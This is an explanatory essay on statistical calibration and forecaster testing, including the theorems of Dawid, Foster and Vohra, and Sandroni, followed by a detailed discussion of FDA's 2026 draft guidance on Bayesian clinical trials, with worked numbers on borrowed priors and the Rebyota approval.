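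A Bayesian interval that uses the same model and a vague prior fails in the same way. For this reason, *Bayesian Posterior Interval Calibration to Improve the Interpretability of Observational Studies* (Mulgrave and Madigan, 2020) proposes recalibrating Bayesian intervals. Bayesians can account for bias by adding it to the model as another unknown with its own prior, but if they leave it out, the rest of the prior can't correct for it. The correction for drug studies in effect supplies such a prior from records, and frequentists can use it too.

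### What a good record proves

A bad record over enough independent cases is strong evidence against a stated error rate, because a sound method rarely produces one. A good record is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because useless intervals can have correct coverage and forecasters who know nothing can pass much subtler tests.

The usual test for forecasters is calibration. On the days when a forecaster gives rain a probability of about 30 per cent, it should rain about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1982 the British statistician Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must be certain, in advance, that they will be calibrated in the long run. Let yₜ be 1 if it rains on day t and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₜ be the forecast probability of rain. By the forecaster's own probabilities, yₜ − pₜ averages zero given everything that happened before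 day t. The sum of these differences over the 30 per cent days therefore behaves like the score in a fair game, and by a version of the law of large numbers their average tends to zero.

The theorem is slightly embarrassing for Bayesians because a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being badly calibrated, yet the records above show that intelligent people often are. As in Doob's theorem, the certainty of good calibration holds only under the forecaster's own distribution.

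Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated too, whatever the weather does. The trick is to randomise. A forecaster without randomness is easy to defeat, because it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and stay dry otherwise. A simple version of the winning strategy uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent:

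1. For each of these percentages, keep a running total of yₜ − pₜ over the days on which you used it. The total is positive if it rained more often than you said.
2. The total for 0 per cent cannot be negative, and the total for 100 per cent cannot be positive. Somewhere in between there must be two neighbouring percentages where the lower one has a total of at least zero and the upper one a total of at most zero.
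3. Choose between these two at random, with chances in inverse proportion to the size of their totals. If either total is exactly zero, use that percentage.

Suppose the totals are +3 for 40 per cent and −1 for 50 per cent. You then say 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4. To see the effect, add up the squares of all the running totals, which measures how badly calibrated you are. The main part of the expected change in this sum, if it rains, is

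2 × [1/4 × 3 × 0.6 + 3/4 × (−1) × 0.5] = 0.15.

If it stays dry, the differences are −0.4 and −0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.5, and the answer is again 0.15 because the outcome cancels out. The remaining part of the change is never more than 1 a day, so the sum grows slowly enough that, in the long run, the totals divided by the number of days stay well below the grid spacing of one tenth. A finer grid reduces the error further. The strategy only requires that the weather does not depend on your random choice.

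Other tests have the same weakness. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) recounts a theorem that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. If a test is likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, then someone who knows nothing can also be likely to pass it, whatever happens. The proof imagines a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the outcomes:

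- Suppose Nature had to reveal its probabilities first. The forecaster could simply announce them, and would probably pass, because the test is fair to people who know the truth.
- By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in such a game if both sides may randomise.
- There must therefore be a random choice of forecasts that gives practically the same probability of passing when the forecaster moves first, against every possible sequence of outcomes.

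This covers any test that ends by a fixed date. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that tests that run indefinitely can also fail if they are prequential, meaning that they judge only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Calibration is such a test.

The audits above still have value despite the theorems, which apply to people who know they will be tested for calibration and care only about passing. Pollsters and physicists were not trying to pass such a test, and many of them failed.

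### Telling knowledge from strategy

An auditor can avoid these results by requiring more information from the forecaster or by assuming more about the data. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that people who know the truth are likely to pass and that an ignorant strategist cannot be sure of passing. Prequential tests can always be beaten without assumptions about the data, so this test also has to use what the forecaster would have said after outcomes that did not occur. Frequentist error rates also depend on unobserved data, and here that dependence helps the auditor guard against strategists. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* instead assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which allows a prequential test to be fair to experts and still resist strategists.

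*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. The aim is a contract that a knowledgeable expert will accept and a charlatan will refuse.

Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, a test devised by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart. The auditor groups the days by what all the forecasters said. On days when one said 30 per cent and another said 60, it can't have rained at both rates. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do, and an ignorant rival then passes only under a very small class of processes. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* proposes a different test, based on the likelihood ratio, which favours the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened. Both methods work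 best when at least one forecaster knows something, because otherwise the auditor learns only who was less wrong.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for distinguishing the days when an event happens from the days when it doesn't. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster always says 50 per cent, and another says 100 per cent before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. In general, the penalty is the sum of a part for poor calibration and a part for failing to separate rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Vohra's strategy controls only the calibration part. A score of 0.2 may be excellent in one climate and poor in another, so a score also has to be compared with another forecaster's score.

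A standard rule for scoring 95 per cent intervals gives each one a penalty equal to its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by leaving out 2.5 per cent of the probability on each side. An infinite interval gets an infinite penalty, and short intervals that often miss by a lot get large penalties on average.

In the running example, the confidence interval has an average charge of 4.68 whatever the true values are. The credible interval's average charge is 3.31 if the true values have the prior's standard deviation of 1, and 7.40 if their standard deviation is 2. The two average charges are equal when the standard deviation is about 1.5. An auditor who has learned enough true values can therefore tell which interval served its users better, even if both statisticians reported 95 per cent in good faith.

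## How a drug regulator checks Bayesian claims

A drug regulator has to judge each trial before anyone knows the drug's true effect, whereas an auditor can score past intervals after learning the true values. Unlike most readers of research, though, the regulator can examine the statistical plan before the trial starts. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on how drug companies should justify Bayesian plans. The draft mainly concerns trials whose primary conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. It is not binding, and a company may propose other methods.

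### Criteria for success

In a conventional trial with one main outcome, the FDA almost always expects a Type I error rate of at most 2.5 per cent. This counts only errors in the drug's favour, so it corresponds to one side of the usual two-sided 5 per cent test. If a trial has several outcomes, the limit applies to the chance of any false success among them.

A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

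Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability that the trial must exceed. The company has to choose a and c in advance and defend the choice.

One way to set the rule is to calibrate it to a Type I error rate. In a trial that aims to show superiority, a is 0, and the statistician raises c until a useless drug succeeds at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a trial with a flat prior has ten equally spaced analyses and stops as soon as the posterior probability of benefit passes 97.5 per cent. By McPherson's figures, its Type I error rate is nearly 10 per cent, and c has to be about 99.5 per cent to reduce that to 2.5 per cent. FDA considers calibration suitable for adaptive trials like this one, in which Bayesian methods guide changes during the trial, and for trials whose priors contain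 no outside information.

When the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, FDA lets the company interpret the posterior directly. A 98 per cent posterior probability of benefit then means a 2 per cent chance that the drug is ineffective, and the question is whether that chance is small enough for the disease being treated. The company can also set the minimum effect, *a*, high enough to outweigh the drug's known risks, or choose the rule that minimises the expected harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. The company needs FDA's agreement to drop calibration.

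### A borrowed prior in numbers

Suppose a trial gives one estimate x of the effect, with a normal error and a standard error of 1, and succeeds if the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 97.5 per cent. With a normal prior of mean m and standard deviation 1, the posterior has mean (m + x)/2 and standard deviation 0.71. The mean must exceed 1.96 × 0.71, or 1.39, so the trial succeeds when x is above 2.77 − m. For a drug with no effect,

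Type I error rate = 1 − Φ(2.77 − m).

In the table, a drug "without benefit" has a true effect of zero or less. The last column assumes that the true effects of the drugs in such trials are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the prior.

| Prior | Estimate needed | Type I error rate | Successes without benefit, if the prior is right | Successes without benefit, if true effects centre on 0 |
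|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.96 | 2.5% | not defined | 4.1% |
| Centred at 0 | 2.77 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Centred at 1 | 1.77 | 3.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Centred at 2 | 0.77 | 22% | 0.4% | 15% |

A regulator who looks only at the Type I error rate would reject the prior centred at 2, since more than a fifth of useless drugs would pass. A Bayesian would reply that, if the prior is right, only 2.3 per cent of drugs lack benefit, and they make up 0.4 per cent of the successes. Their share of the successes must be below 2.5 per cent because every successful trial leaves a posterior probability of no benefit below 2.5 per cent. In the slides *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Harrell distinguishes the chance of a positive result when a drug has no effect from the chance that a drug has no effect when the result is positive.

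Borrowing also makes trials more efficient. If the prior centred at 2 is right, the trial succeeds 81 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent with the flat prior. A trial analysed with the flat prior would need almost four times as many patients to succeed as often.

The last column shows that if the prior centred at 2 has no basis and true effects centre on 0, 15 per cent of successes are drugs without benefit. Usually, though, a prior has some basis. Suppose it comes from an earlier trial of the same size, which gave an estimate of 2, and the effects of drugs in general still centre on 0. Drugs with such a result have true effects averaging 1, and about 2 per cent of the successes among them lack benefit. Honest earlier data therefore protect the regulator fairly well here, even though the prior is too optimistic.

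In this example, a regulator cannot both allow the borrowing and hold the Type I error rate to 2.5 per cent. To restore that rate, c must rise to 98.2 per cent for the prior centred at 1 and 99.7 per cent for the prior centred at 2. With either prior, the trial then succeeds only if the estimate exceeds 1.96, as it would with no prior. For a trial with a single analysis, calibrating a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate therefore cancels the prior, although Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls the effect of such calibration unclear.

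### Checks on the prior

Most of FDA's demands concern the borrowed prior, because so much depends on it. The company should set rules for gathering evidence before it starts searching, and should gather all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug does not work. It should list the sources it left out and explain why. FDA prefers randomised comparisons and data on individual patients, and asks whether the earlier patients, outcomes and standard of care resemble those in the new trial. Where possible, the company should decide how to borrow before it sees the earlier results.

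The FDA often expects companies to discount earlier evidence. If a trial in children used adult results at full weight, the adult data alone might meet the success criterion, and the trial could hardly fail, whatever the children's results. A "power prior" counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. If the prior centred at 2 comes from an earlier trial and each patient in it counts as a quarter of a new one, the prior's standard deviation doubles to 2 and the Type I error rate falls from 22 to 4.5 per cent.

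In other methods, the amount borrowed depends on the new data. A "mixture prior" might give half its weight to the prior centred at 2 and half to a very wide one centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The weight on the earlier evidence rises to 80 per cent if the new estimate is 2 and drops to 28 per cent if it is −1. The Type I error rate is about 8 per cent. FDA notes that such methods protect against a conflict between the prior and the data, but a small trial can detect only a large conflict. In this example, an estimate of 0 still leaves 57 per cent of the weight on the earlier evidence.

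The company should also report how many patients would provide as much information as the prior. In the example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 provides as much information as all the patients in the trial.

FDA asks for simulations of the whole design. For a calibrated trial, the simulations estimate the Type I error rate and the chance of detecting real effects of various sizes. For other trials, the programmer draws true effects from a "design prior", analyses the simulated data with the "analysis prior" that the company will use, and counts how many of the drugs that pass the simulated trial really work. The last column of the table above shows such a calculation with a pessimistic design prior. FDA recommends that companies consider pessimistic cases too.

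The draft advises against using the increase in the Type I error rate to measure how much a prior contributes. FDA considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is none. It also argues that methods like the mixture prior borrow less when the estimate is near zero, but this is less persuasive because a simulated error rate already takes the reduced borrowing into account. FDA still wants companies to simulate a drug with no effect in the new patients, and the share of successes in that simulation is the Type I error rate. Reviewers will therefore see this rate even where it does not have to be below 2.5 per cent.

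The company should plan a sensitivity analysis with other reasonable priors and report the results for different amounts of borrowing. It should also submit its code, software versions and the random seeds used for its posterior draws, so the FDA can repeat the calculation.

### Rebyota

FDA's main example is Rebyota, a suspension of bacteria from donated human stool. Doctors give it as an enema to prevent the return of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes severe diarrhoea. According to FDA's briefing document for its outside advisers (FDA, 2022), the company could not enrol enough patients for two placebo-controlled Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval. It ran one and, as FDA had recommended, combined the results with those of a smaller Phase 2 study in a Bayesian hierarchical model. This model treats the success rates in the two studies as related,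 and the Phase 2 results count for more when the rates are similar.

Treatment succeeded if the patient had no *C. difficile* diarrhoea for eight weeks. Kelly and Schoenfeld (2022) give the success rates:

| Analysis | Rebyota | Placebo | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, one dose | 66.7% | 45.4% | 21.3 |
| Phase 3 alone | 71.2% | 62.4% | 8.8 |
| Phase 3 with borrowing | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 |

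The analysis with borrowed data gave a 95 per cent credible interval of 2 to 24 percentage points for the difference and a posterior probability of 99.1 per cent that Rebyota is better than placebo. Under the trial's design, a probability above 97.50 per cent would count as one positive trial, and a probability above 99.93 per cent could replace two. Rebyota passed only the lower threshold. The higher threshold allows a 0.07 per cent chance of no benefit, close to the 0.06 per cent probability that a useless drug would pass two independent trials at 2.5 per cent each.

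Without the earlier study, the Phase 3 trial would probably have missed that threshold. According to *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products*, 180 patients received Rebyota in Phase 3 and 87 received placebo. With groups of that size, the difference of 8.8 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so a flat prior gives a posterior probability of benefit of only about 92 per cent.

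Nearly all the change came from the placebo group, whose estimated success rate fell by five percentage points while the rate for Rebyota hardly moved. The placebo success rates in the two studies differed by 17 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, which could be chance. But if later patients did better on placebo for some lasting reason, such as better antibiotic treatment beforehand, the borrowed estimate makes Rebyota look more effective than it is.

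The first version of the analysis gave a posterior probability of 98.6 per cent. This rose to 99.1 per cent when the analysts applied the Phase 3 definition of the patient group to the Phase 2 data. Both figures pass the lower threshold, so the change of definition did not decide the outcome. Wang (2022), in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, recorded the review committee's recommendation to approve Rebyota, and FDA approved it that year. Two randomised studies with effects in the same direction are reasonable evidence of a benefit. But the Phase 2 study had already contributed to the 99.1 per cent, so it could not count again as independent confirmation.

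### Should regulators require Type I error control?

In *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (first posted in 2021), Sewell (2024) argues that regulators should accept Bayesian analyses without any control of the Type I error rate. People want to know whether a hypothesis is true given the data, and in Sewell's view the error rate measures something else. Sewell calls Bayesian rules with a Type I constraint "pseudo-Bayesian" and classes them as frequentist methods. The example above supports this description, since with a single analysis the calibrated rule was identical to the ordinary test.

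Sewell's practical argument is that Bayesian plans can require far less testing. In Sewell's example, a factory must show that its product meets a standard of 97.5 per cent on each of 224 measures. To give a good factory a 99 per cent chance of passing, a frequentist plan needs between 6 million and 200 million test items, while a Bayesian plan needs fewer than 60,000. The Bayesian plan stops testing each measure once the data are clear enough. Sewell adds that manufacturers facing excessive demands may be tempted to cheat, for instance by repeating failed tests. However, a factory with so many simultaneous requirements is very different from a drug trial with one main outcome. Some of the saving also comes from deciding the amount of testing as the data arrive, which frequentist sequential designs do too. Even so, in the paper's most extreme case, the calibrated Bayesian rule still needs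 over 300 times as much data as the uncalibrated one.

Dropping the Type I limit gives the company a reason to propose an optimistic prior, because it profits from one. Sewell answers that when company and regulator disagree, the data can determine whose prior prevails. This works well with plenty of data. In the example above, suppose the company's prior is centred at 2 and the regulator's at 0. An estimate of 2, as the company predicted, favours its prior by a factor of only 2.7, and an estimate of 1 favours neither. Such disputes are hardest to settle in small trials, which benefit most from borrowing.

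The case for keeping the limit is that it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the drug. The FDA can check it by simulation before the first patient enrols, and it holds even if the company has chosen its evidence selectively. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the biostatistician Scott Evans and co-authors objected more broadly in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that expanding the use of Bayesian methods endangers the objectivity of clinical trials and could compromise the safeguards that make their results reliable and replicable.

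Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek supported the draft in the same journal, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They think a Type I error rate loses its meaning as a design measure when substantial evidence already contradicts the assumption of no effect. They share the concern about favourable priors, and propose that companies state the prior clearly so that reviewers can assess how it affects the result. They also note that regulators already use prior knowledge informally. A survey of 912 FDA applications found that the agency did not consistently cite its earlier reasoning, and that some approvals after further review came from reinterpreting old evidence.

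This last argument is a good reason to write the prior down, but it does not show that the prior is right. In the Rebyota case, for example, readers can tell from the published figures that the borrowing mattered and mainly affected the placebo group, but not whether the lower placebo rate was the better estimate.

### The comments and the draft's status

FDA took comments on the draft guidance until mid-March 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that commenters supported the guidance overall and mostly disputed its scope, the paperwork and the boundary between calibrated and uncalibrated trials.

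Gelman and colleagues read FDA's draft as requiring Type I error control when the prior contains no outside information, but FDA wrote only that calibrating to a Type I error rate "may be useful" in such designs. The trade group BIO asked when calibration is expected and when it is optional. It wanted FDA to treat borrowing outside information about the treatment effect differently from borrowing it about background quantities, such as the usual recovery rate without treatment. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) also asked when to calibrate, and how to set the posterior threshold at interim and final analyses.

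The drug company EMD Serono suggested that sponsors of uncalibrated trials state in advance how often they will look at the data. Harrell maintains that Bayesian analyses need no correction for repeated looks. That is true if the prior is right, because the posterior means the same thing whenever the trial stops. If the prior is too optimistic, each look adds another chance to declare success too easily, so the company's suggestion is sensible.

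The industry group PhRMA objected that the documentation rules could discourage companies from using priors with little information, although such priors need less justification. PhRMA and BIO also wanted FDA to make clear that Bayesian methods are not only for children's medicines and rare diseases. The American Academy of Pediatrics was more cautious about borrowing data. It noted that adult data may suit adolescents better than small children, and asked FDA not to treat all children as one group. Duke University's Margolis Institute warned that companies cannot always share raw data and algorithms, which would limit FDA's ability to repeat their calculations.

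### European practice

European regulators follow some of the same international guidelines, which regulators and industry agree on through a body called ICH. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the ICH guideline on trial statistics has permitted Bayesian methods since 1998 if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions robust. A guideline completed in 2024 supports Bayesian borrowing of adult data for trials in children, and a draft on adaptive trials describes the benefits of Bayesian designs. The European Medicines Agency and China's regulator have also published on Bayesian methods.

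Although Bayesian methods are permitted in principle, Sewell wrote in 2024 that the European agency, like FDA, still insisted on frequentist criteria for approval. PhRMA has asked FDA to develop a common guideline through ICH. Without one, a company that runs a single trial for both markets might satisfy FDA with an uncalibrated design and still have to show Type I error control in Europe.
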